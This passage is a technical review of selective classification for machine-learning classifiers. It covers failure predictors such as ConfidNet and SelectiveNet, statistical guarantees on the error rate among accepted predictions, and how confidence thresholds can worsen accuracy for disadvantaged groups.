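The best-known predictor for a finished classifier is ConfidNet, which Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, built in five steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual and freeze it.
2. For each training image, record the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. This true-class probability is the target.
3. Feed the classifier's features into a small network of five layers that outputs a number between 0 and 1.
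4. Train the small network to minimize the average squared difference between its output and the target.
5. Copy the classifier's feature layers and fine-tune the copy together with the small network. The original layers still make the predictions.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a follow-up, found that a deeper confidence network did no better.

The hurried 4 from earlier shows why the true-class probability is an attractive target. The maximum softmax probability is 0.70 whatever the writer meant, but the true-class probability is 0.70 if the writer meant a 4 and 0.28 if the writer meant a 9. A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, and one below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, guarantees an error. Between these thresholds the prediction can be right or wrong, though Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the values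 for correct predictions and errors on CIFAR-10.

This clean separation depends on the label, which is unknown at run time. ConfidNet receives only the image, so it minimizes its squared error by predicting the average target over the labels the image might have. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, that average is 0.70² + 0.28² + 0.02² = 0.57. This is the DOCTOR score, which requires no training. ConfidNet can therefore add information only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong.

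A more obvious target is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. It would be the better choice with unlimited data, because its average is exactly the chance of being right, but it did worse on real data. Corbière and colleagues compared the targets by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of real errors among the flagged predictions. On CIFAR-10, the true-class probability scored 49.9% and the 1-or-0 target 48.0%. They attribute the difference to the information that the true-class probability also carries about correct predictions, since it distinguishes one made at 0.55 from one made at 0.99.

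The table gives AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors. All four scores rank the predictions of the same kind of classifier.

| Dataset | Maximum softmax | Dropout | Trust score | ConfidNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (convolutional network) | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.885 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.842 | 0.863 |

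ConfidNet came first each time, but by small margins, and in the later FD-Shifts benchmark it had no consistent advantage over the softmax score.

### SelectiveNet

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) used an exam analogy to argue for training a network to predict and reject jointly. If students may choose five of ten questions, one who studies only the five easiest topics should score higher than one who studies all ten. Likewise, if a network may reject 30% of its inputs, training could focus on the other 70%.

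SelectiveNet has one shared body and three outputs. One output predicts the label, and another gives an acceptance score g between 0 and 1. For a target coverage c, training minimizes

(Σ gᵢℓᵢ) / (Σ gᵢ) + 32 × max(0, c − average g)²,

where ℓᵢ is the prediction loss on image i. The first term is the average loss on accepted images, and the second penalizes the network for accepting too few. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%. Accepting all four costs 0.60, and rejecting only the hardest costs 0.13. Rejecting the two hardest lowers the average loss to 0.10 but adds a penalty of 2.

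The third output also predicts the label, but its loss counts every image equally. This loss makes up half of the total, and the output is not used after training. Without it, the network would start ignoring images before it had learned useful features, and could end up ignoring the wrong ones.

SelectiveNet's coverage penalty doesn't guarantee the target coverage on new images. A model trained for 75% coverage accepted 80.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by using unlabeled images to choose a new threshold on the model's selection output, g. By their formula, using 5,000 such images puts the true coverage within 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

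Their results provide mixed support for the exam argument. At 70% coverage, a network trained for that coverage had a selective risk of 0.32%, compared with 0.51% for one trained for 90% coverage. But at 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a selective risk of 0.79%, slightly below the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%.

### Adding an "abstain" class

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as betting on a horse race. The network divides its money among the labels and can hold some back. A bet on the true label pays o times the stake, and money held back keeps its value. In practice, this means adding an "abstain" class to the softmax and minimizing

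−ln(p_true + p_abstain / o).

At run time, p_abstain is the reject score. The payoff o must lie between 1 and the number of classes, because the model would gain nothing by betting if o were lower and nothing by abstaining if it were higher.

Liu and colleagues note that the best amount to hold back can be calculated from the true label probabilities without any training. The table gives this amount for o = 2.2, the payoff of their best CIFAR-10 network.

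| True label probabilities | Chance of error | Best share to hold back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 30% | 0.55 |
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 30% | 0.22 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 50% | 0 |

This ranking is poor because betting half the money on each of two equally likely labels returns 1.1 times the money whichever one wins, so the gambler has no reason to hold anything back. A network that minimized this loss perfectly would reject the nearly certain input before the one with two equally likely labels. With a payoff below 2, the share to hold back rises in proportion to the chance of error until it reaches 1, which gives the right ranking up to that point. But low payoffs make training difficult. On CIFAR-10, networks with a payoff below 6.3 learned to abstain on everything unless they started with the ordinary loss, which Liu and colleagues used for the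 first 100 passes through the data.

*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds an abstain class, but decides image by image how much to use it. For each training image it keeps a weight t, which starts at 1, and minimizes

−t ln p_true − (1 − t) ln p_abstain.

After each pass, an image's weight t becomes 0.99t + 0.01p_true, where p_true is the probability the network gives the labeled class. If that probability stays at 0.20, t falls to 0.49 after 100 passes, and about half of the training signal for that image then pushes the network toward abstaining. An image that the network learns easily keeps a weight near 1. Rabanser describes a version that delays the averaging so that the network can learn the ordinary task first. The reject-option experiments in *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), a later version of the paper, used no delay.

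### Better classifiers or better reject rules?

The original papers reported steady progress on CIFAR-10. The table gives the error rate among accepted predictions.

| Coverage | Ordinary network, softmax score | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6.79% | – | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |

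The networks behind these figures differ in accuracy before they reject anything. Converting the 90% row into counts for the 10,000 test images shows how much this matters:

| Method | All errors | Rejected errors | Accepted errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network, softmax score | 679 | 419 | 260 |
| Deep Gamblers | 612 | 415 | 197 |
| Self-adaptive training | 605 | 431 | 174 |

Each system rejected 1,000 images. Deep Gamblers caught no more errors than the softmax score did, and it accepted fewer errors because its classifier made fewer in total. Its reject score may still be better than the softmax score, since the errors its classifier did make may have been harder to catch. Testing this requires ranking the same jointly trained network's predictions by each score.

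In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) conclude that the jointly trained methods owe their results to a classifier that generalizes better, and that ranking predictions by the classifier's own class scores works better than ranking them by the added reject output. Liu and colleagues had similarly credited their results to the features the network learned rather than to the rejection score.

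Joint training can therefore still be worthwhile for anyone who can retrain the classifier. After joint training, the softmax score is again the sensible default for ranking.

### The shortage of errors to learn from

A model that predicts a trained classifier's errors needs examples of those errors, but a good classifier makes few on its training data. A network that fits 99.7% of 50,000 training images misclassifies only 150. The CIFAR-10 network that Guérin and colleagues studied misclassified 127 training images, although it got about 630 of 10,000 test images wrong. Training errors are also unusual because the network failed to fit these images even after seeing them many times, so mislabeled and atypical images are probably overrepresented. The network may also have memorized difficult images of the kind it will get wrong in use, which would keep them out of the training errors.

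The true-class probability helps by making correct predictions informative, but on memorized images it is close to 1 almost everywhere. Other remedies supply more errors, and each changes what kind of error the predictor learns about:

| Remedy | What the predictor learns from | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out data | Real errors on unseen images | The classifier has less training data |
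| Augmentation | Errors on distorted copies of images | The predictor may learn to spot distortion |
| Outlier mixing | Blends of familiar and unrelated images | The blends aren't real errors, and the classifier has to be retrained |
| Cross-fitting | Real errors of several similar classifiers | The deployed classifier may make different errors |

Corbière and colleagues tried training ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the training data. On MNIST, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 43.9% to 34.2% for the convolutional network. With accuracy above 97%, the 6,000 held-out digits would have contained fewer than 180 errors, so errors were still scarce. On CIFAR-10 the area fell by one point. On CIFAR-100 it rose slightly, from 73.7% to 73.9%. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of the held-out ones, so the 5,000 held-out images contained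 about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the other 45,000.

Holding out data to learn where a classifier goes wrong is suitable when the classifier makes many errors and data is plentiful. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) discusses methods that set aside half of the training data for this purpose. When data is scarce, holding out that much can make the classifier worse, and the result also depends on how the data happens to be split.

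*OpenMix* (2023) blends training images with images unrelated to the task and trains the classifier to divide its probability between the training image's label and an extra reject class. This trains the classifier to be less confident about inputs that lie between familiar and unfamiliar ones. The paper reports better detection of both misclassified and novel inputs, two goals that often conflict. However, the blended images are only a substitute for ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

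Cross-fitting avoids both the artificial pictures and the loss of training data. A developer might split the data into five parts and train five networks, each on four of the parts. Each network then classifies the part left out of its training. If the networks are 93.5% accurate, 50,000 images yield about 3,250 realistic errors instead of 150. The developer trains the failure predictor on these errors and uses it with a final classifier. This method requires five extra training runs, and the predictor learns only about weaknesses that the final classifier shares with the five networks.

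Song, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *COVER*, used this approach for sleep staging, which assigns a stage of sleep to each 30-second stretch of a brain recording. They had recordings from 20 people. To create the training data for the failure predictor, they left out one person at a time and had models trained on others label that person's sleep. The predictor was a simple logistic regression. Song and colleagues compared scores by accepting the same 20,639 stretches' worth of predictions from each:

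| Score | Errors accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Disagreement with a second model | 2,284 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 1,467 |
| Predictor using the classifier's own outputs | 1,198 |
| Averaging in the second model's probabilities | 1,031 |
| Predictor using both models' outputs | 867 |

The fall from 1,467 to 1,198 shows that the full set of probabilities contained information that is lost when only the maximum is kept. But most of the improvement required a second model, which used hand-designed features of the brain signal. Disagreement between the two models did badly on its own because either model may be the one that is wrong. The comparison used one small group of people and one random seed. Song and colleagues also chose this predictor as their reference only after an earlier, broader set of experiments had missed its planned target.

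### When no predictor can beat the classifier's own confidence

A classifier's largest softmax probability already provides an estimate of its chance of error, with a probability of 0.95 implying a 5% chance. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025) asked when another model can improve on such an estimate. The answer involves multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy overall and within every subgroup that a given class of models can pick out.

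Suppose an X-ray classifier reports a 5% chance of error on every film, but is wrong on 1% of films from fixed machines and 9% of films from portable ones. If the two kinds of film are equally common, the classifier is perfectly calibrated overall. A failure predictor that recognizes portable films can instead report 9% for those and 1% for the rest, and its success shows that the classifier's confidence is wrong on a subgroup.

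The general argument is short for plain right-or-wrong errors. Let e be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, s the classifier's stated chance of error, and L the failure predictor's estimate. The predictor's advantage in average squared error is

E[(e − s)²] − E[(e − L)²] = 2E[(e − s)(L − s)] − E[(L − s)²].

If this advantage is positive, E[(e − s)(L − s)] must also be positive, so errors are more common than stated where L exceeds s, or rarer than stated where L is below s. Either way, the confidence is miscalibrated on inputs that the predictor can identify. Conversely, if a function w of the input, with values between −1 and 1, satisfies E[(e − s)w] = δ > 0, then the predictor L = s + δw has an advantage of at least δ². Training a useful failure predictor is therefore essentially the same task as finding a miscalibrated subgroup. Gollakota and colleagues also found in experiments that loss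 predictors worked better for classifiers with larger multicalibration errors.

A failure predictor can improve on the softmax ranking only if softmax confidence is miscalibrated on some group of predictions. Suppose the predictor recommends rejecting 100 predictions that the softmax score accepts, and accepting 100 that the softmax score rejects. The first 100 have higher softmax confidence than the second 100. If that confidence is calibrated within both sets, the first 100 also contain no more errors, so the swap can't help. When no model of a given class can find a miscalibrated subgroup, a model of that class can therefore do little to improve the ranking.

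A failure predictor can outperform a classifier's confidence by correcting miscalibrated values without changing their order, so Rabanser and Papernot go too far in treating any advantage as a measure of ranking error. A fairer test first recalibrates the classifier's confidence on held-out data, then compares its selective risk with the failure predictor's at the same coverage.

If there were only 150 errors to train on, a failed attempt to train a predictor is weak evidence that the errors can't be predicted. The result also applies only to the class of models tried and the inputs they had. A logistic regression on softmax outputs could fail where a network with access to the image or data from a second sensor would succeed.

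### Failure predictors from 2026

*MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) trains one image network to predict, from the image alone, whether another network will classify it correctly. Training requires only a record of the classifier's right and wrong answers on held-out images. Since the predictor doesn't use the classifier's output at run time, a robot could discard video frames that are likely to be misclassified before running the classifier.

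The classifiers used to test MetaErr were deliberately weak, with accuracies of 64% on CIFAR-10, 23% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on SVHN. Always answering "1", the most common digit in SVHN, would also score about 20% on that dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, accuracy among accepted predictions was 90.9% with the softmax score, 91.5% with MetaErr and 92.5% with the two combined.

These results can't show whether MetaErr works, because some are impossible and others look wrong. The last figure, 92.5%, is impossible because the classifier got only 6,408 of the 10,000 test images right, so even a perfect ordering could reach only 6,408/7,000, or 91.5%. The combined method also exceeds the limit on the other two datasets. MetaErr by itself is almost exactly at the limit, which would mean that it identified nearly every error. No other method in this section comes close to that. Some of the baselines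 look wrong too, since dropout did no better than random ordering, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv found it about as good as the softmax score.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) predicts a classifier's errors from its internal activations. The method treats the activations at five depths of the network as a signal and summarizes its frequencies and statistics. A small recurrent network then uses these summaries to predict whether the classification is wrong. Training starts with natural errors and later adds rotated, shifted, noisy and adversarial images to provide enough failures.

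Three training runs on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed produced detectors with AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 (no better than chance) and 0.962. The paper compares their average, 0.79, with 0.505 for the softmax score. That baseline was probably faulty, because a softmax AUROC near 0.5 is very unusual on this dataset. Corbière and colleagues measured 0.915 with a different network, and the FD-Shifts convolutional network reached 0.937. The detectors' average would be worse than a normal softmax score.

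The proposed explanation also has little support. Arunan J attributes errors to abrupt changes in frequency content between layers, but the measured change was only 1.9% larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones. If both groups follow bell curves of similar width, a difference of that size gives an AUROC of about 0.55. Removing the frequency features raised the AUROC in one run from 0.909 to 0.958, though the two versions trained for different lengths of time. The natural errors used for training and evaluation both came from the validation set, so some test examples may also have been used in training.

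## Statistical guarantees on the accepted predictions

With any confidence score, a threshold that meets the target error rate on held-out labeled data can miss it on new data. A simple way to choose a threshold is to try several on the held-out data and keep the most lenient one that meets the target, but that threshold has often met it by luck. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this method on simulated data with 200 held-out examples and a target of 5%. On new data, the error rate among accepted predictions exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

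### What the guarantee says

A statistical guarantee adds a margin for that luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv require a procedure for choosing thresholds to satisfy

Pr(selective risk > r*) < δ,

where r* is the target and the probability is over the draw of the held-out sample. With r* = 1% and δ = 0.001, fewer than one sample in 1,000 would lead the procedure to a threshold whose true selective risk is above 1%. So r* limits how often accepted predictions are wrong, while δ limits how often the procedure itself goes wrong.

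The guarantee needs no assumptions about the classifier or the score, but it assumes that the data are drawn independently from one distribution, which drift or dependent data would violate. It applies to the average error rate across accepted predictions, so the rate may be much higher for some groups of inputs.

The margin usually comes from the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. At a threshold fixed in advance, each held-out example is rejected, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that if n examples are accepted, the number of errors among them behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, with the selective risk as the chance of heads. After k errors, the upper bound b is the solution of

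Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

If the true selective risk were b, the probability of seeing so few errors in a sample would be only δ. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so b is approximately ln(1/δ)/n.

### The SGR algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), combines this bound with a binary search:

1. Sort the m held-out examples by confidence.
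2. Try the threshold in the middle of the remaining range, and count the accepted examples and the errors among them.
3. Compute the binomial bound, using δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
4. If the bound is below r*, continue with lower thresholds, which accept more. Otherwise continue with higher ones.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, output the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 examples there are 13 steps, and each uses δ/13. The last threshold tried may have failed its test, so a careful user would keep the most recent one that passed.

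Geifman and El-Yaniv used SGR to choose thresholds on half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and checked them on the other half, with δ = 0.001. For a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the second half and got 0.92% of those wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies SGR to identifying molecules from mass spectra, with the same division of δ.

However, the paper's reported bound of 0.99% for the CIFAR-10 result is too low. On the first half, the system accepted 78.22% of about 5,000 images and misclassified 0.79% of those it accepted, or about 31 of 3,911. For these counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.48% with δ/13, and 1.34% even with the full δ. A bound of 0.99% would correspond to a δ of about 0.12. Certifying 1% at this coverage would have required 17 or fewer errors.

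The second half had 36 errors in 3,928 accepted predictions, which is compatible with a selective risk of up to about 1.3%. The experiment is good evidence that a softmax threshold could bring this network's error rate to around 1% at 79% coverage, but it doesn't establish a 1% bound with 99.9% confidence.

### When the threshold comes from the same sample

SGR also has a gap in its proof. The binomial bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but SGR chooses each new threshold using the errors it has already counted. The proof applies the bound to each of the 13 steps and adds up the failure probabilities. The second step has two possible thresholds, though, the third has four, and the whole search could reach almost any of the 5,000, so 13 failure probabilities don't cover them all. *CascadeFilter* (2026) makes the general point that bounds on single candidates are not enough when the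 same data are used to choose among them.

Dividing δ by 13 does work in one important case, when the thresholds come from a fixed list and the true selective risk never rises as the threshold rises. All the bad thresholds, those with a risk above the target, then lie below all the good ones. If a good threshold fails its test, the search moves up and never tests a bad one again. The search can therefore wrongly certify a bad threshold only if every good one before it passed and every bad one before it failed. Only one search path meets this condition, and it has at most 13 steps, so the total probability of certifying a bad threshold is at most 13 × δ/13 = δ.

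Real scores don't always meet this condition. Selective risk can rise with the threshold when a few of the most confident predictions are wrong, as in the split ranking described earlier. SGR also takes its thresholds from the scores in the sample, so the argument doesn't strictly apply even when the score meets the condition.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by treating the choice of threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the risk exceeds the target, and the method certifies the threshold if a test rejects that hypothesis. There are two main ways to keep the chance of any wrong certification below δ.

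One option is the Bonferroni correction, in which the developer fixes a grid of N thresholds before looking at the sample and tests each at level δ/N. The probability that any bad threshold passes is then at most δ, so the developer can choose any threshold that passes.

The other is fixed-sequence testing. The developer orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The method can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test. Because the order is fixed before the data arrive, this happens with probability at most δ.

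Fixed-sequence testing can fail at the start if it begins with the strictest thresholds, because they accept very few examples. Certifying a 1% risk at δ = 0.001 requires at least 688 accepted predictions without an error, so a sequence that begins with a smaller accepted group stops immediately. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes an earlier version of its system that failed this way, testing thresholds in ascending order and certifying nothing in any of 45 combinations of data split and risk budget. The final version uses a Bonferroni correction over 59 thresholds. Starting the sequence at a threshold that accepts enough examples would also help.

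A developer with plenty of data can choose the threshold on one sample and test only that threshold on another, using the full δ. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes this simpler option.

### How many examples a guarantee takes

Suppose a developer has 5,000 held-out examples and sets the significance level δ to 0.001. At some threshold, the system accepts 2,000 of them and gets none wrong. The table shows the risk bound this result certifies, and how many accepted predictions without an error would be needed to certify a risk of at most one in a million at the same δ.

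| How the developer chose the threshold | Level of each test | Certified risk | Needed for one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In advance, or by fixed-sequence testing | δ | 0.34% | 6.9 million |
| SGR, 13 steps | δ/13 | 0.47% | 9.5 million |
| Fixed grid of 100 thresholds | δ/100 | 0.57% | 11.5 million |
| Correction for all 5,000 thresholds | δ/5,000 | 0.77% | 15.4 million |

The required number of examples depends far more on the target risk than on the correction for testing multiple thresholds. Correcting for all 5,000 thresholds instead of SGR's 13 steps raises the certified risk by about 60%, while lowering the certified risk from 0.47% to one in a million takes almost 5,000 times as many accepted predictions. SGR would need about 10.1 million, slightly more than the table shows, because a search over ten million examples has 24 steps rather than 13.

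A classifier with a true selective risk of one in a million would almost never pass a test that requires zero errors in 9.5 million accepted predictions, because it would make nine or ten errors on average. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a true selective risk of about one in 14 million, and the labels would have to be just as reliable.

The choice of bound also matters. Many guarantees use Hoeffding's inequality, which has a simple formula and works for any loss between 0 and 1, but there is no good reason to use it when each prediction is simply right or wrong. For the 2,000 error-free predictions and δ/13, it gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the error rate, ten times the exact binomial bound. In Zhou and Wang's simulations, it certified no coverage in eight of nine settings. With their 200 examples, it couldn't have certified a 10% risk even for a perfect detector.

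Small samples can be enough to guarantee a modest risk target. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) used 134 held-out examples to guarantee a risk of at most 10% with δ = 0.1, though only at 18.5% coverage.

### Guarantees on average

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the same kind of guarantee as SGR, one that holds with probability 1 − δ, but for a wider range of quantities, including the size of errors in a regression and several risks at once. In one test on CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.1, their method set two thresholds together, one for rejecting novel images and one for deciding which labels to list for the rest. It kept the share of ordinary images rejected as novel to the 5% target and the share of label lists without the true label to the 1% target.

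Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee than SGR. It limits the expected loss, averaged over both the held-out sample and the next input, so it has no δ. Suppose the target is 1%, and half of all held-out samples lead to a risk of 0.5% and the other half to 1.5%. The average risk is 1%, so the conformal guarantee holds, but SGR's fails because half of the samples lead to a risk above the target.

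The standard method also requires a loss that can only fall as the threshold becomes stricter. The silent failure rate qualifies, because a stricter threshold never adds accepted errors. With n held-out examples and a target α, the rule picks the most lenient threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next input is an error. With 5,000 examples and a target of 1%, the system may accept up to 49 errors. A fixed-sequence test with δ = 0.001 would allow only 29, because it limits the silent failure rate for nearly every calibration sample, not just on average.

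Selective risk doesn't qualify, because it can rise when the threshold does, and the standard method can then fail badly. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, handles this case by asking how stable the chosen threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when one example is removed. The expected loss then exceeds the target by at most

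2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

K tends to be small when the score ranks errors well, because the running error rate then crosses the target quickly. If the error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the ranking, removing one example can change the threshold a lot.

The paper presents this excess as a limit on selective risk, but the proof averages the loss over all inputs, including rejected ones. Converting that average to selective risk requires dividing by coverage. With 5,000 examples, a target of 1% and an average K of 10, the excess is 0.4 percentage points, so at 20% coverage selective risk could be 2 percentage points above the target. The printed version does not account for this. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses a different statistical method and gives finite-sample guarantees for the average over all inputs and over accepted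 ones.

### Meeting the target by rejecting everything

Dividing by coverage also matters because a guarantee on the silent failure rate alone can be empty, as Li (2026) points out in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*. A system that never answers meets any target, and one that answers 1% of inputs and gets every answer wrong still meets a 1% target.

Li built a system that classifies security alerts by type of attack. In one training run, a classifier met its target without handling any alerts. Retraining with 20 different seeds didn't reproduce the failure, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

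The remedy is to require a minimum coverage as well. If the silent failure rate is at most α and coverage is at least ρ, then

- selective risk is at most α/ρ;
- the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets right is at least ρ − α.

With α = 1% and ρ = 50%, selective risk is at most 2%, and the system correctly handles at least 49% of its inputs. As with SelectiveNet, unlabeled inputs are enough to check coverage.

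A bound on selective risk is harder to meet by accepting very few predictions, because a small accepted group can't pass the test. To certify a selective risk of at most 1% with 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, SGR needs at least 943 accepted predictions, or 19% of the sample. If no threshold passes, the safe response is to reject everything, which always satisfies the guarantee.

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, fix the coverage first. Their method has two stages:

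1. Choose the acceptance threshold so that the system accepts at least a required share of inputs.
2. Among the accepted inputs, output a set of labels instead of a single one, and make the sets large enough to keep the expected loss below the target.

The set for the hurriedly written 4 from earlier might be {4, 9}. The loss must not increase as the set grows. For example, it could be 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise.

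The order of the stages creates a statistical problem. Conformal methods require the new input to be interchangeable with the held-out examples, but setting the threshold from the held-out examples alone treats them differently from the new input. Xu and colleagues include the new input's score when they set the threshold, so they must recalculate it for every input. A faster version reuses one threshold and gives a high-probability guarantee instead. In their experiments, it performed almost identically and was slightly more cautious.

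This method can meet both requirements because it can always enlarge the prediction sets. A set is useful to a radiologist who wants a short list of diagnoses, but a set of two labels is little help to a system that must act on one. The guarantee is therefore less informative about silent failures than SGR's, even when the numerical targets are the same.

### Certifying risk, coverage and usefulness together

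*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, three bounds hold simultaneously: selective risk is below a target, coverage is above a floor, and utility is above a number the method reports. Utility is the average value of the accepted outputs minus a fixed penalty for each rejected input. If nothing in the grid of candidate settings passes, the method returns "infeasible".

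Selective risk is awkward to bound directly because it is a ratio, and both the total loss and the number of accepted inputs vary from sample to sample. Yu and Liu instead compute, for every held-out example,

Z = A × (L − α),

where A is 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one, and L is the loss. The expected value of Z is at or below zero exactly when selective risk is at or below α, provided the system accepts anything. The method bounds this average with an empirical Bernstein inequality, whose margin narrows when the observed values vary little. It uses the binomial bound for coverage and divides δ over all three quantities and every setting on the grid.

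The method improved on a Hoeffding-based guarantee on one segmentation dataset but not on another:

| | COCO | ADE20K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss for an image | Share of mislabeled pixels | 1 if the overlap with the true regions is below 0.3, otherwise 0 |
| Target risk | 10% | 20% |
| Examples used | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| Examples the theorem requires | 2,712 | 2,712 |
| Certified coverage compared with Hoeffding | 22.1% against 0% | 4.3 or 10.7 points lower, depending on the network |

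On ADE20K, the sample was too small for the theorem to apply, so the method gave no valid certificate. The losses also varied much more than on COCO, with a variance among accepted images of 0.087 in one typical setting, compared with 0.006. This is because the ADE20K loss is either 0 or 1, while the COCO loss is the share of wrong pixels, which changes gradually. Part of the Bernstein margin doesn't depend on the variance and shrinks only as the sample grows. At the coverage floor, that part alone was 0.143, which is most of a 20% target.

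The gain on COCO is real, but it is measured against Hoeffding's inequality, which is a weak baseline. Yu and Liu acknowledge that other bounds can be tighter when risk is the only concern. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, their method and a Hoeffding bound that used the measured coverage both certified 27.5% coverage, while the simplest Hoeffding bound certified none. For ordinary classification errors, the exact binomial bound would be the obvious baseline, but Yu and Liu don't test it on risk. The joint certificate therefore looks most useful for graded losses, such as pixel error, and for systems that also need a guaranteed minimum coverage.

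### Valid guarantees on poor scores

None of these guarantees requires a good confidence score, but a poor score usually reduces coverage. Zhou and Wang tested guarantees on detectors that use sound to identify faulty machines, whose scores had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.65. For targets of up to 20%, every rule with a valid guarantee rejected nearly everything. A better score, with an AUROC of 0.835, came from detecting AI-generated images. With the exact binomial bound, it allowed 10% coverage at a 20% target and 72% at a 40% target. When the held-out and test data came from the same random split, the valid rules exceeded their targets in at most 2% of trials, whether the scores were good or poor.

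A lenient risk target can be met even when the confidence score is useless. Suppose the earlier classifier, with 500 errors on 10,000 inputs, used random numbers as its confidence scores. With δ = 0.001, the binomial bound for accepting every input is about 5.7%, so a 6% target is guaranteed at 100% coverage. The system would then reject nothing, and all 500 errors would reach the user. A target below the classifier's 5% error rate would expose the problem, because no threshold on random numbers can reduce the risk.

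## When a guarantee on average fails for groups or changed conditions

A guarantee that at most 1% of accepted predictions are wrong limits an average. Suppose 95% of the accepted predictions are about common cases and have an error rate of 0.5%, while the other 5% are about a small group and have an error rate of 10.5%. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%.

The guarantee holds on average, but an accepted prediction is 21 times as likely to be wrong for someone in the small group as for someone outside it. That group receives 5% of the accepted predictions and more than half of the silent failures.

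The guarantee also assumes that the held-out examples are independent and that later inputs come from the same distribution. Frames from the same video are not independent, and inputs from a new hospital may come from a different distribution.

### How rejection can widen gaps between groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether a reject option protects small groups, as it might if harder inputs get lower confidence. They used five datasets where a classifier can learn a shortcut, such as calling any bird near water a waterbird. They split each dataset by label and shortcut feature, then tracked accuracy in the least accurate group as the confidence threshold rose.

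| Dataset | Task | Shortcut feature | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA (celebrity photos) | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
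| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In the X-ray data, the worst group tended to be patients who had fluid around the lung but no device. Doctors most need to find these patients, because they may not have been treated yet.

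The classifier is often confident when its shortcut points to the wrong label. In CelebA's worst group, usually blond men, it was wrong more often than right, and its wrong predictions tended to be more confident. Raising the confidence threshold therefore removed correct predictions first. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups whose scores follow a bell curve, where a prediction's score is its confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. Raising the threshold steadily improves such a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily worsens it if it starts below.

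Jones and colleagues compared each rejection rule with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but picks them without regard to group. The real rules did substantially worse for the worst group than the hypothetical ones, even where rejection helped that group.

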